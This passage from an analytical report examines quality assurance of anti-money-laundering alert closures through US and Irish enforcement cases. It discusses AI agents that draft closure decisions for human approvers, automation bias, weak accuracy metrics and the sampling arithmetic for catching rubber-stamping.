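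A second case involving the same company gives a rough idea of how far apart the two numbers can be. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) concerns Coinbase Europe, an Irish sister company whose transactions the American company monitored. Configuration faults kept 5 of the system's 21 rules from working fully, and about 30 million transactions went through without proper monitoring between April 2021 and April 2022. When Coinbase ran them through the corrected rules, the system flagged 255,125 for further analysis. Coinbase Europe eventually filed 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, the Irish equivalent of SARs, or about one for every 94 flagged transactions.

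The rules had missed these transactions, so the ratio does not measure how often anyone closed alerts wrongly. One report can also cover several transactions. But if A's alerts were even roughly similar, only a small share of them warranted a report, and nearly all of A's failures would be harmless alerts that someone had handled badly.

That shouldn't be very reassuring. Coinbase Europe also had an ordinary backlog of alerts, which it finished clearing in September 2023. The following month, its board heard that the company had filed 20,419 reports so far that year, and an earlier update had attributed the high numbers to clearing the backlog. The Central Bank of Ireland does not say how many alerts led to those reports, so the share of alerts that needed reporting can't be calculated, but a neglected backlog can evidently contain many cases that the authorities should be told about.

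The results of Coinbase's own re-reviews would be the best evidence on the New York alerts. If Coinbase recorded how many of the 52,000 closures it reversed and how many led to a report, it could compare those numbers with the auditors' failure rates to estimate how often a failed check meant that an alert had been wrongly closed. The order confirms that Coinbase completed the first-level work but does not give the results.

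Redoing the work also cannot recover the lost time. In the Irish case, Coinbase finished rescreening the transactions in August 2022, started reviewing the flagged ones in May 2023 and completed the last in March 2025. Some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transactions, and the Central Bank considered that the delay had made them less effective. Part of the delay came from the group's decision in June 2022 to give resources first to other regulatory problems at the American company. A firm that discovers mass failure in its closed alerts has to find people to redo them while new alerts keep arriving, and often the backlog began because the firm had too few people.

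### Carelessness, training or instructions

The auditors' samples showed that the work was bad but not why. At least three explanations fit. The contractors may have been careless, they may have been willing to work but poorly trained, or they may have faithfully followed inadequate instructions.

The department criticised the training sessions, attendance records and quality checks, and did not accuse the contractors of closing alerts unread. Because its findings concern how Coinbase ran the project, they make poor training a likely cause but don't show how much of the failure it explains.

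Something must have affected almost everyone at A who handled that kind of alert. If half of A's analysts had been careful and properly instructed, the failure rate would have been nearer 50 per cent than 96. A faulty instruction could explain this. If the auditors expected a search that nobody had told A's staff to make, every alert would fail, however carefully someone had worked on it. The high rate doesn't rule out carelessness, though, because a whole firm can be careless, particularly if its managers reward speed. B's 73 per cent could more easily reflect differences between individual analysts.

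It is not clear that heavy workloads caused the failures. An even split of 100,000 alerts among 1,000 people is about 100 each. Each analyst at the small bank that paid $8 million in 2021 handled that many in a day. The true average at Coinbase is uncertain because new alerts kept arriving and contractors did unequal shares. If it was anywhere near 100, many contractors would have finished the job before they had much practice at it.

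Coinbase could have learned more by sorting the failures in other ways. The same omission in nearly every file would suggest a bad instruction or template. Widely varying failure rates among analysts who had the same training and the same kind of alert would suggest that some of them weren't trying or weren't able to do the work. Coinbase could also have tested the training by comparing people who attended the sessions with people who did not, but it had not adequately tracked attendance, so it may not have known who attended.

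This sorting would not show directly whether a particular contractor had examined the evidence. A contractor who never opened the transactions could fail the same check as one who read all of them but misunderstood the procedure. The seven or eight alerts in A's sample that passed are also ambiguous, since a contractor can close a harmless alert correctly without reading it.

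## Canaccord and UBS Financial Services, and what their review records showed

Coinbase's contractors did such poor work that a small sample exposed it. At Canaccord Genuity, a New York brokerage, compliance staff left many alerts unread for years, and two employees created false records of reviews. Canaccord admitted this in March 2026 and agreed to an $80 million penalty. In August, UBS Financial Services, the US brokerage arm of the Swiss bank UBS, agreed to a $125 million penalty. In some cases, its investigators never dealt with the reason for the alert, though FinCEN does not accuse them of falsifying anything.

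### Surveillance reports that nobody read

Canaccord was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell shares at prices it quotes publicly. Between 2018 and 2022 it was one of the five largest market makers in low-priced shares that trade outside the main exchanges. These shares are easy to manipulate because few people trade them and reliable information about them is scarce. Canaccord's software produced surveillance reports, many of them daily, that listed trades with warning signs, and each listed trade was in effect an alert. One report covered possible wash sales, which make a share look more actively traded than it is because the real owner stays the same.

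According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), until late 2021 a team of four, all with other duties, had to review more than 100 different reports. Some reports went unread for months, and others for as long as four years. The wash sales report often ran to more than 50 pages a day, and one employee stopped reviewing it, partly because it was so long and partly because it was unclear what managers wanted reviewers to look for. By the time of the order, a consultant's lookback through old trades had found at least 160 missing SARs.

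The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA, 2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, examined the period from October 2016 to May 2022. It found that more than three-quarters of Canaccord's daily surveillance reports had gone unreviewed for at least a year, and more than a quarter for at least three years.

Staff also skipped large parts of the reports they did open. The report on low-priced shares could contain 50,000 lines a day. To keep the work manageable, the employee responsible for it looked only at trades of more than a million shares that also made up over half of that day's market volume. Canaccord's procedures required staff to review only 15 per cent of the flagged trades near the market's close. The SEC, the main federal regulator of US brokerages, criticises the procedures in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) for not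 explaining how to choose that sample or why the other 85 per cent could go unread.

A consultant found that Canaccord still had no quality assurance of its investigations in November 2023. Independent testers reviewed the firm every year, but through 2022 they missed the gaps in the reports, and FinCEN concluded that they did not adequately understand the risks of the business. The best check came from FINRA, which sampled more than 50 flagged transactions in 2016 and found that the follow-up investigations did not appear adequate. Canaccord fixed only some of the problems.

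### How the false records came to light

FINRA's *Hearing Panel Decision* (2024) deals with one of the two employees, who marked 383 reports as reviewed without reviewing them. He is presumably the person who FinCEN says falsified nearly 400 documents. FinCEN links the falsification to FINRA's requests for evidence, which began in late 2020, but he had already marked 217 of the reports in 2019. He marked the other 166 in September 2021.

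By then FINRA was asking Canaccord how it reviewed suspicious trading. The employee's supervisor and the chief compliance officer called him about the daily report on thinly traded shares. He told them he had reviewed it "sporadically", and they asked for documentation. Staff recorded such reviews by initialling a spreadsheet, which had no column for this report. He added one and put his initials against 137 randomly chosen reports from 2020. He left the others blank because a complete set would have contradicted what he had just told his supervisors.

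Canaccord fired him at the end of that month. According to the SEC, the firm found in 2021 that staff had skipped reviews and falsified the evidence, and then told FINRA, which had already received some of the false documents. In an October 2021 interview, the employee admitted to FINRA that he had not really been reviewing the report on thinly traded shares. The published documents don't show what first made Canaccord doubt his records, but the discovery followed a regulator's questions and an internal investigation, and QA played no part in it. The panel suspended him for 12 months and fined him $10,000.

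The other employee was a compliance officer. FINRA found that she had been putting a senior colleague's electronic signature on regulatory filings and certifying things she knew to be false. Canaccord found out but did not change her duties, which included answering regulators' requests. She later falsified evidence of her own and her colleagues' reviews and gave it to FINRA.

The first employee's false entries were not all equally easy to expose:

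| Reports | His entry | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 217, marked in 2019 | A click on "Reviewed" | He spent an average of 8 to 45 seconds on each report, and some were more than five months old |
| 137 from 2020, marked in September 2021 | His initials in a spreadsheet | The file's metadata dates the entries to September 2021 |
| 27, marked on 20 September 2021 | A click on "Reviewed" | His own admission |

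(Two more reports, which he marked a few days earlier at about 90 seconds each, make up the 383.)

In one batch he marked seven wash sales reports in about a minute. They contained 9,208 trades, which would have taken more than two and a half hours to review at one second each. The surveillance software logged all of this, and his managers could have looked at any time, but according to FINRA they did not check for over four years. (The section on Cigna takes up activity logs.)

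The 27 reports in the last row are more troubling. He spent an average of 13 minutes on each, and they averaged about 22 trades, which works out to a believable pace of roughly 36 seconds per trade. At the hearing, he was evasive about these reports and then admitted that he had not reviewed them either.

If Canaccord had had a QA team, a file review would probably have passed the 137 spreadsheet entries because they had the required initials. A re-investigation might have found suspicious trades that he should have escalated, but, as with Coinbase's contractors, it could not have shown whether carelessness or poor training was the cause. He testified that nobody had trained him.

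QA could also have missed the larger problem, that most reports were never marked as reviewed, because it usually samples finished work. Over about four years at Canaccord, this employee was responsible for 3,063 reports and marked only 979 as reviewed, on 60 days. The other 2,084 would never have appeared on a list of completed reviews. To find them, someone had to compare the reports due with the reports marked.

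### Years without an escalation

FinCEN also criticizes the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance and the head of trading compliance for not asking why many of the surveillance reports led to no escalations over several years. The team as a whole did make some escalations. FINRA counted two from its reviews in 2017, one in 2018, four in 2019 and 13 in 2020.

A reviewer could not have seen this warning sign in any one file. Most alerts are harmless, so a report with no escalation looks normal, and so does the next one. It becomes suspicious only as the total grows. If a share *r* of flagged trades deserve escalation and a competent reviewer reads them all, the chance of no escalations in *n* trades is

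(1 − r)ⁿ

With *r* at 1 per cent, 100 trades would produce no escalation 37 per cent of the time, so that result alone is no cause for concern. For 300 trades the chance is about 5 per cent, and for 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. The formula treats the trades as independent, but suspicious trades tend to cluster, so long runs without one are more likely in practice than these figures. A manager also has to estimate *r*, perhaps from earlier years or by re-investigating a few hundred trades. Even so, Canaccord's reports flagged thousands of trades, and years without an escalation from them should have prompted questions.

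There could have been several reasons for the absence of escalations. Perhaps nobody was reading the reports, the readers did not know what suspicious trading looked like, the reports were filtering out the trades that mattered, or there was nothing to find. At Canaccord, each of the first three was true of at least one report. An absence of escalations therefore can't identify the fault, but it is easy to notice, and a manager could have followed it up by opening ten recent reports and asking who had read them.

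A review that only counted escalations would also have recorded at least one failure as a success. In August 2019, Canaccord's head of trading compliance recommended filing a SAR on trading in Blue Eagle Lithium, whose shares the SEC had suspended the month before, but Canaccord never filed one.

The two managers' own penalties were small. In June 2025 FINRA suspended Canaccord's former chief compliance officer and its former head of trading compliance and fined them a combined $15,000 (Jarvis, *FINRA Fines Ex-Canaccord Compliance Head Over Monitoring*, 2025).

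This warning sign is weaker when an AI agent drafts the decisions. The agent will recommend escalating some alerts, so the totals can look normal even if the approver accepts every draft unread. The worked calculation uses the nearest equivalent, which is how often she changes a draft's decision.

### Alerts that UBS investigated without answering

UBS Financial Services had already settled with FinCEN in 2018 over poor monitoring of foreign currency wires, and had expected a new automated system by mid-2019. The system arrived in March 2021, but it missed some wires and lacked important details about others. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against UBS reports more than 61,500 inadequately monitored wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between 2019 and mid-2023. As at Canaccord, the auditors were little help, since UBS's internal audit group wrongly concluded in 2020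 that the firm had adequate temporary controls.

For commodities accounts, the temporary control was the faulty spreadsheet mentioned earlier. It was supposed to flag households that sent or received more than $300,000 in foreign currency wires in a month, but it undercounted the totals for about two years, so hundreds of transactions raised no alert. UBS later reviewed those transactions and finished in 2021 without filing any SARs. FinCEN examined that review and found serious gaps.

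UBS escalated an alert on one customer, a Venezuelan financial institution, mainly because some wires lacked originator information. The investigator asked the local UBS branch for the information, got no reply, and never established who had sent the money. UBS escalated an alert on another customer, based in Mexico, mainly over possible pass-through activity. The investigator did no meaningful analysis of the transactions that showed signs of it.

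UBS did not investigate a separate group of alerts. Staff built the spreadsheet by hand from four systems and sometimes included wires from other types of account by mistake. UBS closed the alerts on those wires as "generated in error" or outside the scope of the control. These reasons were accurate, because the spreadsheet was only for commodities accounts, but the wires were real and nobody confirmed that another system was monitoring them properly. Until March 2021, the system for those other accounts captured the dollar amounts but not the foreign currency or the foreign party.

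A re-reviewer can look for such gaps by setting the alert's reason beside the recorded work:

| Reason for the alert | Work on the alert | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wires with no identified originator | A request that the branch did not answer | The originator's identity |
| Possible pass-through activity | No meaningful analysis of the transactions | When the money arrived and left, and why |
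| A wire that strayed in from another type of account | Closure as "generated in error" | Any examination of the wire |

Before reading the investigator's conclusion, the reviewer would do best to write down what evidence would settle the alert. For pass-through activity, that means the dates and amounts of money entering and leaving the account, and a reason for the movement. She can fail a file that contains none of this.

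The third row is harder. A re-reviewer who checked the closure against the procedure would probably pass it, since the wire really was outside the spreadsheet's scope. She would have to ask where the wire should have gone instead. Sorting closures by their stated reason might help, because the same phrase on dozens of alerts would suggest a fault in the system that no single closure reveals. (FinCEN reports that this happened on multiple occasions but gives no number.)

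Comparing the alert with the customer's profile also helps. UBS listed one customer as a professor at an American institution, though he had moved to Russia in 2013 to work at a technical university. Between 2014 and 2022 he received more than $2 million from a Russian account in his own name. Two of the wires set off alerts because of the link to Russia, and UBS closed both alerts without further investigation. A re-reviewer who compared the profile with the wires would have had reason to ask why a professor at an American institution was receiving so much money from his own account in Russia.

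A consultant's later, broader lookback led UBS to file dozens of SARs covering hundreds of transactions. The two lookbacks did not cover exactly the same wires, so this does not prove that the first one was wrong about any particular customer. But the first lookback reviewed hundreds of missed transactions and produced no reports, which should have raised the same question as Canaccord's years without escalations.

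### What the UBS order requires of QA

The order requires UBS to hire an independent consultant to review the parts of its anti-money-laundering programme that contributed to the violations. The review must cover how investigators deal with escalated concerns, and the QA, quality control or independent testing of their work. The order does not prescribe a QA programme, and the passage on this review, which Sphinx quotes, sets no sampling rate, pass mark or method of re-review.

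FinCEN is more specific about the consultant's own tests. The consultant must test high-risk customers twice, once at the start and again after UBS has made its improvements. The sample can come mainly from customers whom UBS rates as high risk, but it must include some rated medium or low risk. This is a sensible safeguard, because the professor in Russia was rated low risk and a sample of only high-risk customers would have missed him. FinCEN may also name particular accounts for testing, and the consultant must report the sampling method and the number of customers tested.

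UBS must then adopt the recommendations or propose alternatives, and FinCEN can waive as much of the penalty as UBS spends on the review, up to $15 million. The order against Canaccord requires a lookback for missing SARs but no changes to QA. Canaccord has since left the market-making business, where most of the problems arose.

### Poor records and convincing ones

UBS's investigators did poor work and documented it poorly, so a careful reader could find the gaps. At Canaccord, the initials in the spreadsheet met the firm's standard for a completed review even though no review had taken place. Re-review is much better at finding failures like UBS's than failures like Canaccord's.

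Canaccord could have made falsification harder by requiring a sentence or two about the trades in each report instead of only initials. The employee would then have had to invent 137 explanations for trades he had not examined, and a re-reviewer could have checked some of them against the data. An AI agent that drafts the explanations from the actual trades would remove most of this protection.

People did the reviews at both firms, however, and the Canaccord employees knowingly created false evidence, which is different from careless approval. An approver who accepts an AI agent's draft without opening the transactions may honestly believe that the agent is reliable and that a quick read of its reasons is enough. Her click comes close to what the Canaccord employees did if the bank has told her that it confirms she examined the evidence, but it is not a false statement if it only accepts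 the recommendation.

Her carelessness may also be harder to prove than his dishonesty. Much of the evidence against him came from the dates, because he had to go back and fill in old reviews. She approves each draft under her own name on the day it arrives, so every date in the file is genuine.

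## Closures made or drafted by software, from Community Federal to AI agents

Canaccord's employees pretended to have reviewed alerts, whereas at Community Federal Savings Bank, a small bank in Queens, New York, software closed most of the alerts without human review. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises federally chartered banks, announced an order against the bank in May 2026.

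### Alerts that software closed alone

Community Federal had about $866 million in assets at the end of 2025, but it handles payments for much larger businesses. It provides US dollar accounts for the money-transfer company Wise and issues Crypto.com's prepaid card, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*. Its payments business grew quickly after 2020, and the OCC found that its controls did not keep up.

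The OCC's consent order criticises both the system the bank used to raise alerts and the one it used to sort them. The thresholds for raising alerts did not suit the payments business. The sorting system had faults in its logic, data and methodology, so it closed alerts that should have gone on for further review, and it closed "a very high percentage" of all the alerts it received. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

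A very high closure rate does not by itself show that a system is closing alerts wrongly. *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, a paper by Sardine, which sells AI agents for compliance work, puts the share of alerts that firms close as false positives at over 95 per cent. A system that closes 95 of every 100 alerts may have passed on the five that matter, or it may have closed those five and passed on five harmless ones. Someone has to re-examine closed alerts to find out which.

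The order doesn't give the closure percentage. It also doesn't mention sampling or quality assurance, so it's unclear whether the bank ever re-reviewed the alerts its software closed. It does criticise the internal auditor for missing weaknesses in the anti-money-laundering programme and not effectively testing the riskiest areas.

Sampling could have worked well here, because a software fault produces the same error repeatedly. If a fault had wrongly closed one in ten of these alerts, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one wrong closure. Once a re-reviewer confirmed one, the bank could have traced it to the faulty logic and retrieved every other alert closed in the same way.

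Faults in the data are harder to find. The OCC also found that the bank did not understand what some of its payments customers did for a living. A re-reviewer who compared their transactions with poor customer profiles might have passed the same alerts the software did.

The OCC did not fine the bank, but it ordered an outside consultant to look for missing SARs. American Banker reports that this review will cover the automatically closed alerts. The bank said it had started improving its compliance well before the order. A 2020 agreement with the OCC had already required a plan to control money-laundering risk, and five of the seven directors who signed the 2026 order had also signed that agreement.

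Having a person approve each closure would help only as far as the approver catches the software's mistakes. Closures by Community Federal's system were also plainly the work of software, and an approver's name on the record would make them look like human decisions.

### How Sardine's framework divides the work

Sardine describes a design in which an AI agent drafts every decision and a compliance officer approves it. Several financial institutions used its agents for more than three months, mostly to check new customers' identities and compare names with sanctions lists. The company says the design also suits transaction monitoring alerts.

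A bank first gives the agent its written procedures, or past reviews in which compliance officers explained their reasoning. It tests the agent on old cases, then runs it in "shadow mode" alongside the staff. Once the agent goes live, it gathers the records for each case and recommends a decision, with a short explanation, links to the data and a summary of the steps it took. An officer can accept the recommendation, reject it or investigate further.

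Sardine compares this to the four-eyes principle. The two participants leave very different records, however:

| | What the audit trail should contain |
|---|---|
| The agent | Every screen it opened and every click, the data sources and models it consulted, and its full reasons |
| The approver | Her name, her decision, the time, and comments if she made any |

An auditor could replay the agent's work click by click but would know almost nothing about the approver's work. The approver has links to the evidence, but the framework doesn't require her to open them. A bank could presumably log her clicks in the same detail, and the section on Cigna considers how useful such a log would be.

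The later checks also focus on the agent. Sardine recommends regular tests against benchmark cases, periodic independent reviews of the agent's performance, and an automatic warning when its accuracy drifts. If the bank later lets the agent decide some cases alone, a compliance officer reviews a sample of them. A bank could follow all this advice and learn a good deal about its agent while still having approvers who never open a record.

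### Marking the agent against its approver

Sardine calculates the agent's accuracy in live use by comparing its recommendations with the approver's decisions, which the company treats as correct. At one client, compliance officers agreed with 100 per cent of the agent's recommendations to accept a customer and 90 per cent of its recommendations to decline one. Sardine concludes that its agent "onboarded no bad actors", but that follows only if the officers would have recognised every bad actor.

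The trouble shows up in a simple formula. If a share *w* of drafts is wrong, and the approver corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and never changes a right one, then

measured accuracy = 1 − w × c

Here *c* is her catch rate, and *w × c* is her change rate, the share of all drafts whose decision she changes. Suppose an agent recommends dismissing 1,000 alerts and is wrong about 50 of them, so its true accuracy is 95 per cent.

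| Approver's catch rate | Drafts she changes | Agent's measured accuracy | Wrong closures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 100 per cent | 50 |
| 50 per cent | 25 | 97.5 per cent | 25 |
| 90 per cent | 45 | 95.5 per cent | 5 |
| 100 per cent | 50 | 95 per cent | 0 |

On this measure, an accuracy of 100 per cent means only that nobody changed a draft, so the agent gets its best score when the approver approves drafts without reading them.

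The officers at Sardine's client overturned one in ten of the recommendations to decline, so they can't have been rubber-stamping everything. Sardine attributes the difference to the caution it builds into its agents, and that may be right. Alternatively, the officers may have examined the refusals more closely because a customer who is wrongly turned away may complain. A criminal who is wrongly accepted won't complain, and likewise nobody outside the bank is likely to object when an alert is dismissed.

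Sardine's timings raise a similar doubt. At another client, a sanctions review used to take 5 to 20 minutes. With the agent, it took about 30 seconds if the agent had cleared the name (55 per cent of reviews) and about a minute if the agent had found a partial match (45 per cent). Thirty seconds may well be enough to see that a customer and a sanctioned person have different dates of birth, but it is not enough to look through a caterer's deposits and search for the owner's other accounts.

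The timings are also hard to reconcile with the client's overall gain. The new average is about 44 seconds, so each review was roughly 7 to 28 times faster, yet the same staff handled only twice as many. Perhaps they spent the spare time on harder cases, or there weren't enough alerts to fill it. Or the 30 seconds may leave out some of the work, in which case the officers were more careful than the figure suggests.

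Sardine advises banks to have a person approve every case at first and, once the team trusts the agent, to consider letting it decide some lower-risk alerts alone. If that trust is based on an accuracy figure that measures how often approvers agree with the agent, the most careless team will see the highest figure and may be the first to move to automatic closure. That team would then be in Community Federal's position, with several months of high accuracy figures to justify the change.

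Shadow mode gives a better measurement if the staff reach their own decisions without seeing the agent's. Disagreements between them are then evidence about both the staff and the agent. A bank could keep doing this after launch by withholding the agent's draft on a small random share of alerts, though staff would have to work those alerts the old way.

### What US regulators ask of the approver

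Sardine built its framework around SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that US regulators issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced both SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on applying it to anti-money-laundering systems.

A footnote in the new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. Even for the older kinds of model it covers, regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so Community Federal would normally be too small. Community Federal's sorting system also wouldn't count as a model if it only applied fixed rules with no statistical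 theory behind them.

Some of the guidance is still useful for thinking about agents. It recommends "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's output with what actually happened. Sardine compares the output with what an approver decided after reading it, which is a much weaker test. The real outcome of a dismissed alert rarely becomes known, so re-investigating it is usually the nearest substitute.

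The regulators promised to ask "in the near future" for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The right amount of involvement depends on factors such as the possible consequences,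 whether the bank can reverse them, and the volume of work. The framework sets no requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may look at.

An approver who accepts drafts unread doesn't meet the OCC's description of a human in the loop because she hasn't reviewed them, even though she would appear to meet it on paper. This could also distort the bank's rating of the agent's risk, which the OCC's examiner framework (2026) suggests may depend partly on the degree of human oversight. For example, the framework says a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting could be less risky than a simple agent that can start transactions. That is reasonable if someone checks the drafts, but otherwise the drafting agent is in effect deciding which alerts to close, under the lighter controls meant for an assistant.

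The OCC used AI to help prepare its framework, and according to a footnote, a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. A reader can't confirm this from the document, though there is no reason to doubt it. Similarly, a QA reviewer can't tell from the caterer's file whether the approver opened the deposits.

The draft EU guidelines described earlier would restrict automatic closure, so a bank in the EU might have to show that its approvers really review the closures drafted by software.

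### How often people pass a wrong draft

Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have started to worry bored employees will miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right. Psychologists call the broader tendency automation bias, which means relying too heavily on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews research showing that people using older automated systems, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, overlooked problems the system failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. The draft for the caterer's alert could lead a reviewer to make both mistakes, because it leaves out the owner's personal account and recommends dismissal. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the result.

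In one randomised experiment in that review, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

The finding about effort applies quite directly to alerts. Accepting a draft usually takes one click. To reject it, the approver may have to find the evidence, write her own reasons and send the alert to an investigator, who may ask her questions about it. A bank could make the effort more equal by letting her reject a draft with one line about what looks wrong. It could also require her to enter a fact from the underlying records before accepting, though she may find ways round that, as discussed in relation to scorecards. Labelling data is very different from deciding whether to escalate a suspected crime, so the size of the effect could be quite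 different in a bank.

Some error rates are available from medicine, where doctors now approve clinical notes drafted by software. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. If these figures are shares of notes with at least one such error, and the checking added no new ones, then checking removed all such errors from about 88 per cent of the faulty notes.

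That catch rate is encouraging, but the rate for alerts is likely to be lower. Well over half of those notes contained a serious error, which gave anyone checking them good reason to stay attentive. An approver whose agent is right 97 times in 100 might review dozens of drafts without finding an error. A doctor can also check a note against her memory of the patient, while the approver has probably never met the customer.

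According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. The caterer's draft has this problem, since every statement in it is true and the approver would have to think to ask about an account it never mentions. Review time may also matter. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each drafted note, about nine times as long as Sardine's client spent on a name that the agent had cleared.

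*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of AI-drafted notes from doctors' appointments, measured how much doctors changed the drafts. The software vendor reported this for 960 of the 7,545 notes. Doctors typically changed 9 per cent of the words in those notes, and they left 143 of them (14.9 per cent) exactly as the AI wrote them.

The share of words a doctor changes doesn't measure how many errors the doctor catches, since a doctor can rewrite half a note and miss a wrong dose, or read every word and find nothing to correct. One doctor changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another 69.3 per cent. Some of that difference reflects the type of work, because the median was about 8 per cent in family practice and 34 per cent among ear, nose and throat specialists. Doctors' preferences in writing style probably explain some of it too.

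A bank that compared how often its approvers change drafts would face the same difficulty, because an approver with easier alerts has less to change. Assigning alerts at random would make the comparison much fairer, because the approvers would receive similar drafts. A gap that persisted over a few thousand alerts would then have to come from the approvers. It still wouldn't show which approver was right, because an approver can change more drafts by escalating harmless alerts.

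A bank couldn't simply adopt a catch rate from these studies. The 88 per cent looks optimistic for alerts, and an approver who accepts everything has a catch rate of zero, so any calculation about approvers has to cover a wide range of rates. A bank could measure its own approvers' catch rate with planted test cases, which the section on airport screening describes.

### AI agents that check every closure

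A bank whose staff can re-review only a sample of closures might have software re-review all of them. Besides the QA agents mentioned earlier, McKinsey describes "critic" agents that review other agents' output and rerun the work if they find a minor fault. It still recommends QA sampling for the operation as a whole. Sardine suggests using agents to check compliance officers' decisions, arguing that people get tired and software applies a policy more consistently.

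Torres and colleagues' system includes two automatic checks. The first confirms that every record the draft cites exists and that the amounts and dates match. If it finds an error, the system sends the draft back to the language model with a note of what is wrong. The second alters the facts to see whether the recommendation changes as it should. In the caterer's case, it might remove the festival dates. If the system still recommended dismissal for the same reasons, its original recommendation would not have depended on the festivals.

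The second check tests whether the stated reasons matter to the decision. When the researchers removed a key piece of evidence, the full system responded appropriately 76 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a version without this check.

Neither check did much to stop the system missing suspicious alerts. With both checks, the system escalated only 75 per cent of the alerts it should have, compared with 73 per cent without the second check. The full system may have marked some of the rest for monitoring instead of dismissing them. A crude threshold rule escalated 78 per cent, but more than four-fifths of its escalations were false alarms, compared with just under half for the full system.

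One likely reason is that the checks use the same records as the draft. They can show that the draft describes those records accurately, but they can't reveal records the system never retrieved.

In a hypothetical month, the bank closes 4,000 alerts, 120 of them wrongly. In 80 of those 120, the agent never found the relevant account. In the other 40, it had the right records but misjudged them. An AI checker re-reads every closure using the agent's own records. It catches 36 of the 40 misjudgements and none of the 80 failed searches, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 3,880 correct closures.

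| | Closures | Wrong closures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 230 | 36 |
| Passed by the checker | 3,770 | 84 |
| Total | 4,000 | 120 |

The checker is well worth having because re-investigating the 230 alerts it flags can uncover 36 wrong closures, whereas 230 alerts drawn at random would contain about 7. Because it checks every closure, it also covers approvers who close only a few alerts, whom a random sample could miss.

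But the checker has a catch rate of 30 per cent, and a bank could easily believe it was 90 per cent if it tested the checker only on misjudged records, which are the easiest errors to collect or invent. A report that software had checked every closure would be accurate but misleading, because 84 wrong closures would remain, instead of the 12 that would remain if the catch rate were truly 90 per cent across all the errors.

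Using a different company's model as the checker might help with the 40 misjudgements, though two models trained on similar text could make some of the same mistakes. It wouldn't help with the 80 failed searches if both models received the same records. For those, the checker needs to run its own search, starting from the customer and pulling every connected account, before it receives the draft.

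The Federal Reserve guidance similarly advises banks to consider the combined risk of conventional models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods, since one fault could affect several at once. A drafting agent and a checker that share a search tool closely fit that description, though the guidance does not apply to them.

People therefore need to re-investigate a random sample of the closures that the checker passed. In the invented month, about 2.2 per cent of those closures are wrong, so re-investigating 200 would turn up four or five errors if the reviewers searched widely enough. Those cases would be the bank's main evidence that the checker had a blind spot.

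Full coverage can also put an upper limit on the share of wrong drafts an approver catches. Suppose she closes 600 alerts in a month and correctly changes three other drafts from dismissal to escalation. The checker flags some of her closures, and re-investigation confirms that nine were wrong. She caught 3 of at least 12 wrong drafts, so her catch rate was no more than 25 per cent. A 5 per cent sample of her closures would, on average, have included fewer than one of the nine.

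To judge whether she was rubber-stamping drafts, the bank would have to look at which errors she missed. If she approved several drafts whose totals didn't match the linked transactions, she probably wasn't opening the links. If every error she missed depended on an account the draft never mentioned, a conscientious approver could have missed them all too.

Unfortunately, contradictory totals are just what an automatic check can correct before she sees the draft.

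## A worked calculation of what a five per cent sample finds

QA can catch a rubber-stamper only when the agent makes a mistake, because a correct draft becomes a correct closure whether or not she looks at it. The calculation below uses an invented team to show how few of those mistakes a 5 per cent sample finds.

The team has ten approvers. Each receives 1,000 of the agent's drafts a month, all recommending dismissal, and either accepts the draft or escalates the alert. QA draws 50 of each approver's 1,000 at random and re-investigates them. The agent is wrong in 2 per cent of its drafts. A careful approver catches 70 per cent of the wrong drafts and a rubber-stamper catches none. The re-reviewer finds 80 per cent of wrong closures and never marks a correct one as wrong. These rates are assumptions, though the 70 per cent is deliberately lower than the 88 per cent from the clinical notes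 discussed earlier.

### One month of sampling

QA finds something in a file only if the agent was wrong, the approver missed it and the re-reviewer didn't. If *w* is the agent's error rate, *c* the approver's catch rate and *r* the re-reviewer's, then

finding rate = w × (1 − c) × r

For the rubber-stamper this is 0.02 × 1 × 0.8, or 1.6 per cent of files. For the careful approver it is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.48 per cent. (The sample includes the few alerts she escalated. Leaving those out would raise her figure to 0.49.)

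If the agent's errors are independent, the chance of finding nothing in *n* files is (1 − finding rate)ⁿ. With 50 files, that is about 0.45 for the rubber-stamper and 0.79 for the careful approver.

| Findings in 50 files | Rubber-stamper | Careful approver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 per cent | 79 per cent |
| One | 36 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Two or more | 19 per cent | 2 per cent |

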